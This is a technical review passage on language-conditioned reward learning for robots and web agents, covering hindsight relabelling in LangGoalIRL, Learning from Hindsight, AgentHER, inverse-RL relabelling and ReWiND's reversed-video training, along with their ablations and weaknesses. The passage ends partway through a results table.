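People describe the same route in different ways, so Zhou and Small wanted a generator that could produce several instructions for one route. Their variational goal generator has a random input $z$, a list of 128 numbers that can represent choices such as which landmark to mention. Given a route $\tau$, the network computes a mean and a variance, draws $z$ from the corresponding normal distribution $p(z\mid\tau)$, and generates the instruction word by word from $z$ and $\tau$.

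During training, the human instruction is available too, and a separate encoder uses it to estimate which $z$ would have led to that wording. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid\tau,G)}\big[\log p(G\mid z,\tau)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau,G)\,\|\,p(z\mid\tau)\big),$$

where $q$ is that encoder's distribution. The first term is large when the generator can reproduce the human instruction from $z$ and the route. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It keeps the two close, because after training the generator has only the route to work from. Zhou and Small report no comparison with a generator that lacks $z$, so the value of this extra machinery is unknown.

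### One route through the training loop

One expert route in the dataset leaves a room by the door near a fireplace, follows a hallway and ends beside a bed. LangGoalIRL would use it as follows.

1. Before training, the generator writes two more instructions for each demonstration. One instruction that it wrote for this route mentions the same fireplace, hallway and bed in different words. The new pairs join the demonstrations, which triples the set to about 42,000 pairs. Zhou and Small call this expert goal relabelling.
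2. The policy practises on one of these instructions. Suppose it turns the wrong way in the hallway and stops in a kitchen. This rollout, with the instruction that the policy was following, becomes a negative example for the discriminator.
3. The generator looks at the same rollout and writes something like "go past the fireplace, turn left and wait near the stove". The rollout with this new instruction becomes a positive example. Half of the discriminator's positive batches come from such pairs and half from the demonstrations. This is hindsight goal relabelling.
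4. The kitchen instruction joins a pool of practice goals, from which the policy draws half of the time. If it later ends up in the pantry while practising on this instruction, the generator describes that route as well. This is hindsight goal sampling.

Steps 2 and 3 give the discriminator the same walk to the kitchen twice with opposite labels, a pairing that the human demonstrations don't contain. Only the instruction differs between the two examples, so a discriminator that doesn't use the instruction can't fit both.

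The loop also assumes that every rollout shows an expert way of reaching wherever the agent ended up. An agent that circled the hallway twice before reaching the kitchen would still supply a positive example, although the real experts always took the shortest path. The labels can also contradict each other. When the policy follows its instruction correctly, the rollout becomes a negative example for the original instruction and a positive example for a near-synonym. LangGoalIRL has no filter like AGILE's, which would remove some of these false negatives.

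### The ablation in seen buildings

Zhou and Small tried every combination of the three techniques, with and without hindsight experience replay, which relabels rollouts for training the policy but does not change the discriminator's examples. The table gives average success rates over eight runs of a million steps each. The fourth column, derived from the training procedure, shows whether generated instructions appeared in the discriminator's positive examples, its negative examples or both.

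| Rewritten expert instructions | Relabelled rollouts as positives | Generated practice goals | Generated text among | Success rate | With experience replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | neither | 0.449 | 0.464 |
| yes | – | – | both | 0.450 | 0.459 |
| – | yes | – | positives only | 0.427 | 0.101 |
| – | – | yes | negatives only | 0.399 | 0.378 |
| yes | yes | – | both | 0.504 | 0.491 |
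| yes | – | yes | both | 0.444 | 0.452 |
| – | yes | yes | both | 0.503 | 0.476 |
| yes | yes | yes | both | 0.530 | 0.521 |

Rewriting the expert instructions made no difference by itself, and relabelling rollouts for the discriminator made the policy slightly worse. Combining the two raised the success rate by more than five percentage points, and using all three techniques raised it by eight. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.02, except for the version that scored 0.101.

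Zhou and Small attribute the harm from relabelling alone to generated text appearing only in positive examples. The policy trained only on human instructions, so every negative example had human wording, while half of the positives had generated wording. The discriminator could therefore recognise generated instructions and score them highly whatever the agent did. Because the training target for positives was 0.95, it could reach the lowest possible loss on the examples with generated instructions by outputting 0.95 at every step, without learning anything from them about routes.

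Generated instructions are probably easy to recognise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* that Prevalent, a set of a million machine-written instructions for Room-2-Room, has only a third of the vocabulary of the 14,000 human ones.

In this version the policy never trained on generated instructions, so it could not receive the unearned reward. The damage was presumably indirect, since the discriminator could no longer learn anything about actions from half of the positive examples. Adding experience replay exposed the policy to the error directly by training it on rollouts with generated instructions, which the discriminator scored highly regardless of the action. Success fell to 0.101.

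Using generated practice goals alone created the opposite imbalance. The policy's rollouts under generated instructions became negatives, and no positive example had such wording, so the discriminator could give a low score to every example that did. Zhou and Small explain the drop to 0.399 more broadly, as the discriminator failing to generalise to the sampled goals.

Either rewriting expert instructions or generating practice goals corrects the imbalance that relabelled rollouts create. In both cases, the policy sometimes practises on generated text and fails, which puts that text among the negatives. Pairing relabelled rollouts with either technique gave almost identical success rates, 0.504 and 0.503. Balance alone isn't enough, because rewritten instructions and practice goals without relabelled rollouts reached only 0.444.

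This kind of leakage can occur wherever a program writes the text for one class of examples. *SugarCrepe* (2023) found it in several tests in which a model must choose the right caption for an image over a subtly wrong one. Because the generated wrong captions read differently, a model that never saw the image could pick the right one, and it outscored many vision-language models. Żołna and colleagues used a penalty against such shortcuts, but it requires someone to know which features are irrelevant. LangGoalIRL doesn't need that knowledge because it puts the same kind of text in both classes.

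### Relabelling for the reward and for the policy

Experience replay alone raised success from 0.449 to 0.464, a gain about the size of the variation between runs, and it slightly lowered the score of the full method. Zhou and Small point out that replay helps most when rewards are rare, whereas their discriminator supplies one at every step. Replay also can't correct the reward, because it only gives the policy more examples scored by the same discriminator.

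The best evidence that augmentation improved the reward is that adding relabelled rollouts raised success from 0.444 to 0.530 when rewritten expert instructions and generated practice goals were already in use. The relabelled rollouts change only the discriminator's positive examples, so the policy can have benefited only through the reward. The reward became a better training signal for this policy, though it may still have been inaccurate for many routes that the policy did not take.

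The network's design mattered about as much as the data augmentation. Zhou and Small's version of LC-RL differs from LangGoalIRL without augmentation mainly in lacking attention over the words, and its success rate in seen buildings was 0.359. Attention therefore added nine percentage points, compared with eight for the three augmentations together.

### New buildings

| Method | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
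|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.445 | 0.300 |
| LC-RL, adapted | 0.359 | 0.216 |
| AGILE, adapted | 0.231 | 0.253 |
| LangGoalIRL without augmentation | 0.449 | 0.308 |
| The same with experience replay | 0.464 | 0.306 |
| LangGoalIRL | 0.530 | 0.357 |
| LangGoalIRL after practice in the new buildings | – | 0.491 |

Without augmentation, learning a reward was hardly better than copying the expert. Augmentation raised success in unseen buildings by five points. Letting the agent practise in those buildings, where it had no demonstrations or human instructions, raised success much more. To set up this practice, Zhou and Small used behavioural cloning to train a second policy that ignores instructions and moves as an expert plausibly might. They ran it through the 11 buildings, used the generator to write instructions for 15,000 of its routes, and treated the results as demonstrations.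 They then trained the discriminator and the main policy for another million steps with the same loop.

The agent's success depended on how the routes were chosen. When it explored at random instead, 15,000 routes led to a success rate of 0.347, slightly lower than with no practice. With 5,000 random routes the rate was 0.274, compared with 0.452 for 5,000 routes from the cloned policy. Random routes make poor demonstrations even when their descriptions are accurate, which suggests that the plausible routes contributed more here than the relabelling loop did. Zhou and Small did not report a version that used the generated demonstrations without the loop. The figure of 0.491 also reflects adaptation to the 11 buildings, which the agent had already seen before the test.

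Methods that train policies directly have since achieved much higher success rates on this task. Wang and colleagues reached 86% in unseen buildings and 85% on the official test, where people reach 86%. In a version of the task where the agent moves freely instead of jumping between viewpoints, *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) reports that, with no training on the task, its model reached 81% on a sample of 100 routes.

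### Errors in the generated instructions

LangGoalIRL treats every generated instruction as a correct description of its route, but Zhou and Small's examples contain apparent mistakes. For one route, the human directions go through a bedroom to reach a bathroom, but the generated ones leave out the bedroom. For another, the human directions end behind two white chairs, while the generated ones continue past the chairs into a large room and stop at a couch. If the human was right, pairing the generated directions with this route teaches the discriminator that an agent has reached the couch when it is still at the chairs.

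Zhou and Small measured the generator with BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, which was 0.341 in seen buildings and 0.316 in unseen ones. In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked people to follow instructions in a Room-2-Room simulator and found that BLEU did not predict whether they reached the goal. The test included two earlier generators that resemble LangGoalIRL's but have no random input. People following their instructions reached the goal 36% and 42% of the time in unseen buildings, and 42% and 48% in seen ones. With new human-written instructions for the seen routes, people reached it 75% of the time. Nobody ran this test on LangGoalIRL's generator, so its error rate is unknown.

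Errors in generated instructions can cancel the benefit of having more instructions. Wang and colleagues trained one navigation policy on the 14,000 human instructions and others on generated sets of 1.0 million and 4.9 million. On a success rate that penalises detours, the policy trained on the human set scored 55.9%, against 54.8% for the 1.0 million set and 50.1% for the 4.9 million set. To filter out bad instructions, they gave each generated instruction to a trained policy and kept it only if the policy retraced the original route, or nearly did. They rewrote the rest with an improved generator and repeated the process. LangGoalIRL has no comparable check, so its gains came despite any errors its generator made, and a filter might have increased them.

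### Testing the reward directly

Zhou and Small inferred the quality of the reward from the policy's success. They did not test whether the reward scored a correct route above a wrong one, or whether a fresh policy could learn from it. Bahdanau and colleagues ran something close to the second test on AGILE by making all red square blocks immovable, which cut the policy's success on instructions about those blocks from 98% to 52%. Further training on the frozen reward raised it to 69%, so the reward was still useful after the environment changed.

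Zhao and colleagues ran a version of the first test on Room-2-Room. They trained a model to score how well an instruction fits a route, using the human training set, paraphrases of its instructions, and negative examples with altered directions, landmarks or paths. They measured how well the scores separated good generated instructions from bad ones for 340 routes, counting an instruction as good if at least two of three people had reached the goal with it. The area under the ROC curve was 0.737 for the full model and 0.697 without the altered negatives. In a slightly simpler version of the model, adding paraphrases raised the area from 0.683 to 0.722. Augmentation thus improved the scores, with no policy involved, although 0.737 is still far from reliable. Zhao and colleagues suggested using the model as a reward but didn't try it.

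The 14,025 training instructions are also a lot of data compared with five drawer videos, and Zhou and Small report no results for smaller sets. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) tested a language-conditioned reward with five to ten demonstrations per preference. A robot arm carries a mug past a person, a table and a laptop, with instructions such as "stay away from the laptop". A language model lists which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter to the instruction. Training then adds random noise to the other numbers and penalises any resulting change in the reward.

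Hwang and colleagues tested the learned reward by using it to rank pairs of unseen trajectories and comparing the rankings with those of the true reward. LC-RL needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match their method. The researchers also had a language model complete vague instructions, so that "stay away" became "stay away from the table" if the demonstration avoided the table. The completed instruction was right 76% of the time. An ambiguous demonstration can yield several instructions, which could in principle enlarge the dataset, but the average was only 1.12 per demonstration. Most of the reduction in data came from the noise, which leaves the true score unchanged as long as the language model has correctly identified what matters.

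## Relabelling failed attempts with pretrained models: Learning from Hindsight and AgentHER (2026)

LangGoalIRL learned to describe its rollouts from about 14,000 human instructions. Five drawer videos are too few to train a network to do this, but a pretrained model that can already describe images might replace it. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) describes two difficulties with relabelling in language. One is the lack of a rule for turning states into sentences, which Zhou and Small had also noted. The other is choosing which of several true descriptions should become the new goal. For example, if the arm misses the drawer handle and pushes a cup to the left, "push the cup to the left", "touch the cup" and "move something" are all true of the attempt.

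Earlier researchers avoided both difficulties by building each labeller for a single environment. Some used a simulator to record what had happened. Others used the environment's reward signal to train a network that described what had happened, or paid people to write the descriptions. Each new environment therefore needs its own simulator, reward signal or annotators.

### Choosing or writing the description

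Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, had a model choose descriptions from a list. They had 80,000 demonstrations by people steering a robot in an office kitchen, and annotators described 2,800 of them. Their method, DIAL, uses these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. CLIP then compares the first and last frames of every other demonstration with 18,719 candidate instructions. They added the best matches to the training data, trained a policy on it by behavioural cloning and tested the policy on 60 new instructions.

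| Labels added | Share of labels that were accurate | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.5% |
| 17,013 (CLIP probability at least 0.3) | 76.0% | 56.3% |
| 38,516 (at least 0.2) | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| 128,422 (at least 0.1) | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| 800,000 (ten for each demonstration) | 57.0% | 35.0% |

The two best policies differ by only three successes in 80 trials, but the policies trained on the two sets with the least accurate labels did worse than the one trained without relabelling. The size of those sets alone doesn't explain this, since a policy trained on 240,000 labels, 65.3% of them accurate, still succeeded in 48.8% of trials. DIAL's task was also easier than relabelling failures, because its demonstrators were competent and each video showed someone completing some task.

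Sumers and colleagues had the vision-language model Flamingo write its own labels for a simulated agent's episodes. The agent, told only to "lift an object", picked up one of ten things in each of about 10,000 episodes. They gave Flamingo the last image of each episode, asked "What is this object?", and used its answer as the instruction for a second round of behaviour cloning. The agent's success at lifting a named object rose from 7.1% to 64.4%, compared with 97.9% with perfect labels.

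Giving Flamingo 32 worked examples raised the share of labels containing the right name from 54.7% to 77.2%, but the agent's success rate fell to 52.9%. Without the examples, Flamingo's wrong labels were mostly irrelevant to the ten objects and did little harm. With them, it guessed one of the ten names when uncertain, so the agent learned to lift a plane when told to lift a car. Discarding the least confident half of these labels raised the success rate to 78.6%. The agent's success depended most on how often a label was right when it named one of the ten objects, so a labeller that can decline to answer may be more useful than one that is right more often overall.

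### Learning from Hindsight

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, relabel a robot's failures while it is still training. Their policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The underlying algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs the policy several times on one instruction, eight in their simulations, and compares the rewards within the group:

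$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R+\delta},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\delta$ is a small constant. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every $\hat{A}_i$ is 0 and the group teaches the policy nothing.

Learning from Hindsight (LfH) gives such groups a second instruction. Suppose a robot is told to "put the green container in the bowl" but keeps grabbing a roll of tape instead.

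1. If the group's mean reward is below 0.8, LfH picks one of its failed attempts at random.
2. A VLM receives the video, the original instruction and a list of the objects in the scene. If the gripper touched nothing, it should output "Nothing", and LfH drops the attempt. Otherwise it writes an instruction of under 20 words for what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl".
3. In a separate query, the VLM checks each of the eight videos against the new instruction. It must compare the first and last frames and answer yes, no or unsure, which LfH converts to rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5.
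4. The policy trains on the eight attempts as if it had received the new instruction, alongside the ordinary update for the original one.

If two attempts put the tape in the bowl, one is unclear and five fail, the mean reward is 0.31. The successes then get an $\hat{A}_i$ of about 1.6, the failures about −0.7 and the unclear attempt about 0.4. In a group of mostly failures, an "unsure" label therefore makes the unclear attempt more likely rather than having no effect.

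The policy chose its actions under the original instruction, so training on them under the relabelled instruction requires a correction. The exact correction takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new instruction to its probability under the original, and multiplies these ratios over all steps so far. The median product was about $2\times10^{-12}$, too small to learn from. Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which is biased but stable.

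#### Results and controls

The initial policy never succeeded at "close the microwave", a simulated task. After 60 training steps, LfH reached a 60% success rate, while GRPO stayed at zero. The main tests used four sets of ten simulated tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the instructions in scenes the policy has already seen. Averaged over these sets and four runs, LfH took 6 steps to reach the performance at which GRPO levelled off after about 30. LfH also beat a version of GRPO that used rewards from RoboMETER, a learned progress model that scores attempts only against the original instruction.

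On a real robot arm, the policy had trained on 20 demonstrations of each of nine other tasks and at first could not put the green container in the bowl. After 160 attempts, its success rate was 56% with LfH and 22% with GRPO. Each figure comes from a single training run.

LfH changes both the instruction and the reward, and it gives the policy more groups to learn from. Xu and colleagues separated these effects with several controls. Replacing the new instruction with a paraphrase of the original, or having the VLM score attempts under the original, gave only marginal gains over GRPO. Random rewards also helped little. Another control kept all the attempts and rewards but shuffled the new instructions between groups. Success on the microwave task fell from 94% to 0%, so the policy was learning from the match between instruction and behaviour.

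Removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option slowed learning. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the labels were wrong. The same VLM writes and checks each instruction, so the check may repeat the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues warn that the VLM can still describe events that did not happen. In one of their examples, the robot had been told to put a wine bottle in a bowl, but the VLM relabelled the attempt as pouring the bottle's contents into the bowl.

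### AgentHER

Software agents, which are language models that complete tasks by browsing websites or calling other programs, leave a record that is already text. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, relabels their failures offline and trains new agents on the result. The paper calls a new request $\hat{g}$ a valid hindsight goal for a trajectory $\tau$ if it meets two conditions:

- the agent's observations support every factual claim that $\hat{g}$ implies;
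- two independent language models each give a confidence of at least $\theta$ that $\tau$ is a successful demonstration of $\hat{g}$.

A threshold of $\theta=0.5$ worked best.

AgentHER first discards runs that crashed or contain serious errors, such as invented observations. GPT-4o-mini then lists the findings from each remaining run, writes a request that the run would satisfy, and rates its confidence. Qwen2.5-72B reads the request and the full trajectory and gives a separate confidence rating. If either rating is too low, GPT-4o-mini tries again, for up to three attempts in all.

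The filter is weaker than the definition. One of the two judges is the model that wrote the request, so only the other, Qwen, is independent. The published algorithm also has a fallback for requests that the first judge rates between $0.8\theta$ and $\theta$. With $\theta=0.5$, a request it rates 0.45 can enter the training set without being checked by Qwen, while one it rates 0.9 is excluded if Qwen rejects it.

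Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and tested the trained agents on 200 other tasks. The table shows results for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Three annotators judged whether samples of the accepted pairs were valid.

| Training data | Success | Invalid labels |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 17.8% | – |
| AgentHER | 26.5% | 2.9% |
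| With one judge | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| Without the confidence filter | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| With random goals for the failures | 20.4% | – |

Agent Workflow Memory, the strongest competing method, reached 22.4%. On ToolBench, a test of calling outside programs, AgentHER raised success from 61.2% to 72.6%. Even training with random goals beat training on successes alone, so roughly 2.6 points of the 8.7-point gain may come from seeing more web browsing, regardless of the labels. Annotators found about 4 invalid pairs among 137 with two judges and 10 among 169 with one. These counts are small, so the benefit of the second judge is less certain than the percentages suggest. The annotators also considered 39% of the rejected pairs valid, so filtering discards usable data.

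One of AgentHER's own examples shows that judges can accept a new goal that the agent's answer doesn't meet. A user wanted a list of open issues that nobody had updated for 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, kept the 8 that had been updated recently, and reported that there were 8 open issues and none was stale. The other three were apparently the ones the user wanted. AgentHER's new goal was to list all open issues with their labels and dates, and both judges accepted it because the agent had retrieved all 11, although its final answer mentioned only 8. Training on this trajectory with the new goal teaches a model that an answer missing three issues is complete.

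### Relabelling as inverse reinforcement learning

Nobody who wanted a list of all open issues would filter them by date. Instead of checking whether the new goal is true of an attempt, one can ask for which goal the attempt would have been a good choice of behaviour. This is the question of inverse reinforcement learning, with a known list of tasks in place of an unknown reward. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, derive the answer from the maximum-entropy model. If $R_g(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$ under task $g$, and $p(g)$ is how common the task is, the probability of relabelling $\tau$ with $g$ should be

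$$q(g\mid\tau)\propto p(g)\,\frac{\exp R_g(\tau)}{Z(g)},$$

where $Z(g)$ is the sum of $\exp R_g$ over every feasible trajectory. Dividing by $Z(g)$ corrects for easy tasks, on which many trajectories score well.

For example, a robot arm is supposed to put a cup in a drawer but only opens the drawer. It could have done four things, and the two possible new labels, "touch something" and "open the drawer", are equally common.

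| Behaviour | Reward for "touch something" | Reward for "open the drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 3 | 2 |
| Touch the cup | 3 | 0 |
| Touch the table | 3 | 0 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 |
| $Z(g)$ | $3e^3+1\approx61.3$ | $e^2+3\approx10.4$ |

The formula gives a higher probability to "open the drawer", although choosing the task with the highest reward would label the attempt "touch something", since 3 is more than 2. An agent trying to open the drawer would open it with probability $e^2/10.4$, about 0.71, compared with $e^3/61.3$, about 0.33, for an agent trying to touch something. The probability of "open the drawer" is therefore $0.71/(0.71+0.33)$, or 68%.

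Hindsight experience replay is the special case in which a trajectory gets a reward of 0 if it ends at the goal and minus infinity otherwise. When the goal is a sentence, the same reward makes $Z(g)$ the number of behaviours that fulfil it, at least in a world as simple as this one. Three behaviours fulfil "touch something" and one fulfils "open the drawer", so the formula gives the more specific description three times the weight.

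*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) independently proposed a similar method. It compares an attempt with stored earlier ones and chooses the task on which the attempt matches or beats the largest share of them. If the stored attempts are the four in the table, opening the drawer matches or beats all of them on both tasks. Ties go to the task on which the attempt most exceeds the current policy's expected return. A policy that picks among the four behaviours at random has expected returns of 2.25 and 0.5 on the two tasks. The attempt exceeds these by 0.75 and 1.5, so the method again chooses "open the drawer".

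Li and colleagues tested the labels directly by running a trained policy on 1,000 simulated tasks with known settings and having each rule pick the matching task from 100 candidates. Their rule recovered fairly closely how heavily each task penalised energy use, while choosing the task with the highest reward did poorly. However, these trajectories were near-optimal, and a clumsy failed attempt may not match any of the candidate tasks.

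Both methods also need $R_g$ for every candidate task, which is what a reward model is supposed to learn. A partly trained reward model could estimate $R_g$, but its training labels would then depend on its own estimates.

### Easy and accidental goals

Neither LfH nor AgentHER calculates $Z(g)$. AgentHER prompts for a new request as complex as the original, but its judges check only whether the trajectory satisfies the new request, and a request becomes easier to satisfy as it loses conditions. In another of Ding's examples, an agent looked for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that had a vegan menu and opened late on Sundays. The new goal dropped the requirements for a star and late opening. For language models that follow instructions with several constraints, *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) explicitly deletes the constraints that a failed answer missed and sets the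 answer's reward to 1, so the new goal is never harder than the old one.

LfH's group comparison partly guards against trivial instructions. If the VLM writes an instruction so easy that all eight attempts fulfil it, their rewards are equal and the policy gets no update. A reward model trained on the same pairs would instead receive eight positive examples of a trivial goal.

LfH's contact rule removes attempts in which the arm only hovered, but it can miss accidents, such as the arm bumping a cup while reaching for the drawer. "Push the cup to the left" is then an accurate label for an unintended movement. This is worse for a policy, which would copy the clumsy route, than for a classifier that only detects whether the cup moved. It also matters for a progress reward, which would count every frame of the reach towards the drawer as progress in pushing the cup.

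Relabelling also changes the balance of the data. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), it changed the ratio of passing to failing attempts from 1:1 to about 2:1. The added successes show whatever outcomes a weak policy happens to reach, which may be far from the original goal. For example, relabelling could add a thousand positive examples about cups to the five drawer videos, but none of an open drawer.

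### Better policies, and the missing test of the reward

Both 2026 papers mainly report better policies. LfH uses a VLM's judgements as rewards but never trains the VLM, so its results don't show that relabelled failures improve a reward model. AgentHER trains agents to imitate the relabelled trajectories, and the agents' success rates give little evidence of how well any model would score a new attempt.

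Part of AgentHER comes closer to reward learning. It also uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected examples. The preferred example is the trajectory with its new goal $\hat{g}$, and the rejected one is the same trajectory with its original goal $g$. Leaving aside a weight for the severity of the failure, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(\hat{g},\tau)-s(g,\tau)\big),\qquad s(g,\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau\mid g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid g)},$$

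where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before training and $\beta$ is a constant. The score $s$ acts as an implicit reward for how well the trajectory fits the goal. Without these pairs, success fell from 26.5% to 24.0%.

Ding did not test $s$ for scoring new attempts, and it may do so poorly for two reasons. First, DPO normally compares two answers to the same prompt, so a normalising constant that depends on the prompt cancels out. Here the prompts differ and the constants may not cancel, which is the problem of easy tasks again. Second, the preferred goal is always machine-written and the rejected one is always original, so the model can lower its loss by recognising the wording, much as LangGoalIRL's discriminator did when generated text appeared only among its positive examples. LfH avoids this imbalance because each new instruction applies to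 the whole group, usually including attempts that fail it.

A reward model could train on both halves of such a pair, with a high label for the goal the attempt achieved and a low label for the goal it missed. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) criticises methods that imitate relabelled attempts for discarding the missed goal. But no work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a reward model on failures relabelled with what they achieved and then test its scores. LangGoalIRL's ablation is still the closest evidence, and it too measured the policy rather than the reward model's scores.

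Recent reward models that learn from failures tend to keep the original instruction and grade the attempt. For *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), people watched failed robot attempts, policy rollouts and human videos and gave each partial credit from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The reward model in *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) learns to predict progress, success and the type of failure. *RoboReward* (2026) turns successes into failures, the opposite of hindsight relabelling.

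Another alternative is to infer what a failed attempt was meant to achieve. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) uses a VLM to guess the intended outcome of a single failed human video and write candidate reward functions for it. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to infer rewards from behaviour and tested it on gestures that reached towards a goal without picking anything up or putting it down. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 for closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for the true reward. For a reach that misses the drawer, inferring the goal would recover "open the drawer", whereas hindsight relabelling would produce a sentence about the cup. However, the network needs training data with known rewards, and where those data did not cover the states a policy might explore, the policy could sometimes exploit the inferred reward.

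## Playing demonstrations backwards to imitate failure: ReWiND (2025)

Hindsight relabelling needs failed attempts, which someone has to collect by running a robot. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) instead imitates failures by playing part of each successful video backwards. If a robot reaches for a cup and grips it, the reversed frames show the hand letting go and moving away, which looks something like dropping the cup. The reward model learns to lower its score during the reversed part.

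ReWiND is short for "rewards without new demonstrations". Zhang and colleagues start with 15 to 20 tasks in one setting, such as a tabletop with two robot arms, and about five demonstrations of each. They train a reward model on these demonstrations, then use it to train a policy on related tasks that have an instruction but no demonstration.

### The progress loss and the rewind loss

The first part of the training objective is progress regression with an added term for mismatched videos:

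$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R_\theta(o_{1:t},g)-\frac{t}{T}\right)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_\theta(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},g)^2.$$

In the second sum, $o^{\text{other}}$ is a video of an unrelated task, and its target is 0 at every frame. For example, a video of an arm folding a towel should score 0 under the instruction "open the drawer". This forces the model to use the instruction. But an unrelated video usually shows different objects, so the term probably does little to help the model distinguish the top drawer from the bottom one.

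The second part handles the reversed videos. A program picks a split point $i$ and a number of frames $k$ at random. It keeps frames 1 to $i$, appends frames $i-1$ down to $i-k$, and discards the rest of the video. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rewind}}=\sum_{t=1}^{i}\left(R_\theta(o_{1:t},g)-\frac{t}{T}\right)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left(R_\theta([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}],g)-\frac{i-t}{T}\right)^2,$$

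where the square brackets join the forward frames to the reversed frames so far.

For example, a ten-frame video might show a hand gripping a drawer handle at frame 5 and starting to pull by frame 6. If the video is split at frame 6 and rewound for three frames, the clip ends with the drawer sliding shut, the hand letting go and the arm backing away. The last row of the table gives the scores of a model that only counts frames.

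| Position in the clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Target | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Frame counter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The frame counter makes no error on the original video. On the rewound video, its squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.56, all from the last three frames. Rewinding therefore penalises the "time has passed" rule, which plain progress regression favours.

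A model trained on reversed clips can still learn wrong rules, such as scoring the arm's position instead of progress on the task. Each reversed frame keeps the target it had in the original video, so the model can fit the whole clip by judging from each frame alone how far the arm has moved along its usual path. When a video of a drawer being opened runs backwards, the drawer shuts as the arm retreats, so no clip shows one without the other. If the grip slips in a real attempt, the arm may follow its usual path while the drawer stays shut, and such a model would still give the attempt a high score.

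Zhang and colleagues rewind a video 80% of the time and, independently, use a mismatched pair 20% of the time. In a tenth of the rewound videos, they reverse only the last three frames to imitate attempts that nearly succeed. They chose these rates in small early trials and did not tune them further.

### Generated instructions and a code for the first frame

A language model rewords the instruction for each task, so that "dispose trash" also appears as "throw away garbage" and "put waste in can". Zhang and colleagues report adding 5 to 10 instructions per task, but each simulated task had one original instruction and four generated ones, and each real task had one original and nine from Mistral-7B, a small open model. Each time the program uses a video in training, it picks one of the video's instructions at random.

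The mismatched pairs take their instructions from the same wordings and have a target of 0, so a generated instruction does not by itself indicate success, unlike in LangGoalIRL when it uses only relabelled rollouts.

DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, processes each frame, and a pretrained sentence encoder processes the instruction. Zhang and colleagues left both encoders fixed, because fine-tuning them on so few demonstrations sometimes hurt generalisation, and trained only a small transformer that combines their outputs. A transformer usually receives a position code with each input, a list of numbers that marks it as first, second and so on. The reward model needs some information about order to tell a push from a pull. But Zhang and colleagues sample 16 frames from every video, so the eighth frame of a complete demonstration always has a target of 0.5. If every frame had a code, the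 model could predict the target from the code alone, so they put a code on the first frame only.

This makes counting harder but not impossible. The transformer scores each frame using a weighted average over that frame and the earlier ones. With equal weights, the marked first frame makes up $1/t$ of the average over $t$ frames, so the model can work out $t$. The rewound clips are still needed to make counting a bad strategy.

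### Tests of the reward on unseen tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests in Meta-World, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks such as pressing buttons and opening doors. They used 20 training tasks with five demonstrations each, all from a scripted controller. To these 100 videos they added about 356,000 trajectories, with some 59,000 distinct instructions, from Open X-Embodiment (Open-X), a public collection of robot recordings. The 100 videos made up a fifth of every training batch, so each was used about 4,000 times.

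Zhang and colleagues tested the reward on 17 other tasks that look like the training tasks but need new motions, such as closing a door instead of opening it. The first test measured how well the score rose over time in successful demonstrations. The second used attempts by policies at different points in their training, with two failures, two near-successes and two successes per task. The average score should rise from failures to near-successes to successes. The rank correlation for a task is 1 if it does and 0.5 if one neighbouring pair of groups is in the wrong order. For the third test, they wrote three new wordings of each task's instruction by hand, then repeated the first test on a single video with the original and new wordings.

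The table shows how altering one component of the full model at a time changed the results. All the columns are rank correlations except "gap", the average difference in score between neighbouring groups of attempts.

| Model | Successful demonstrations | Ranking of attempts | Gap | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
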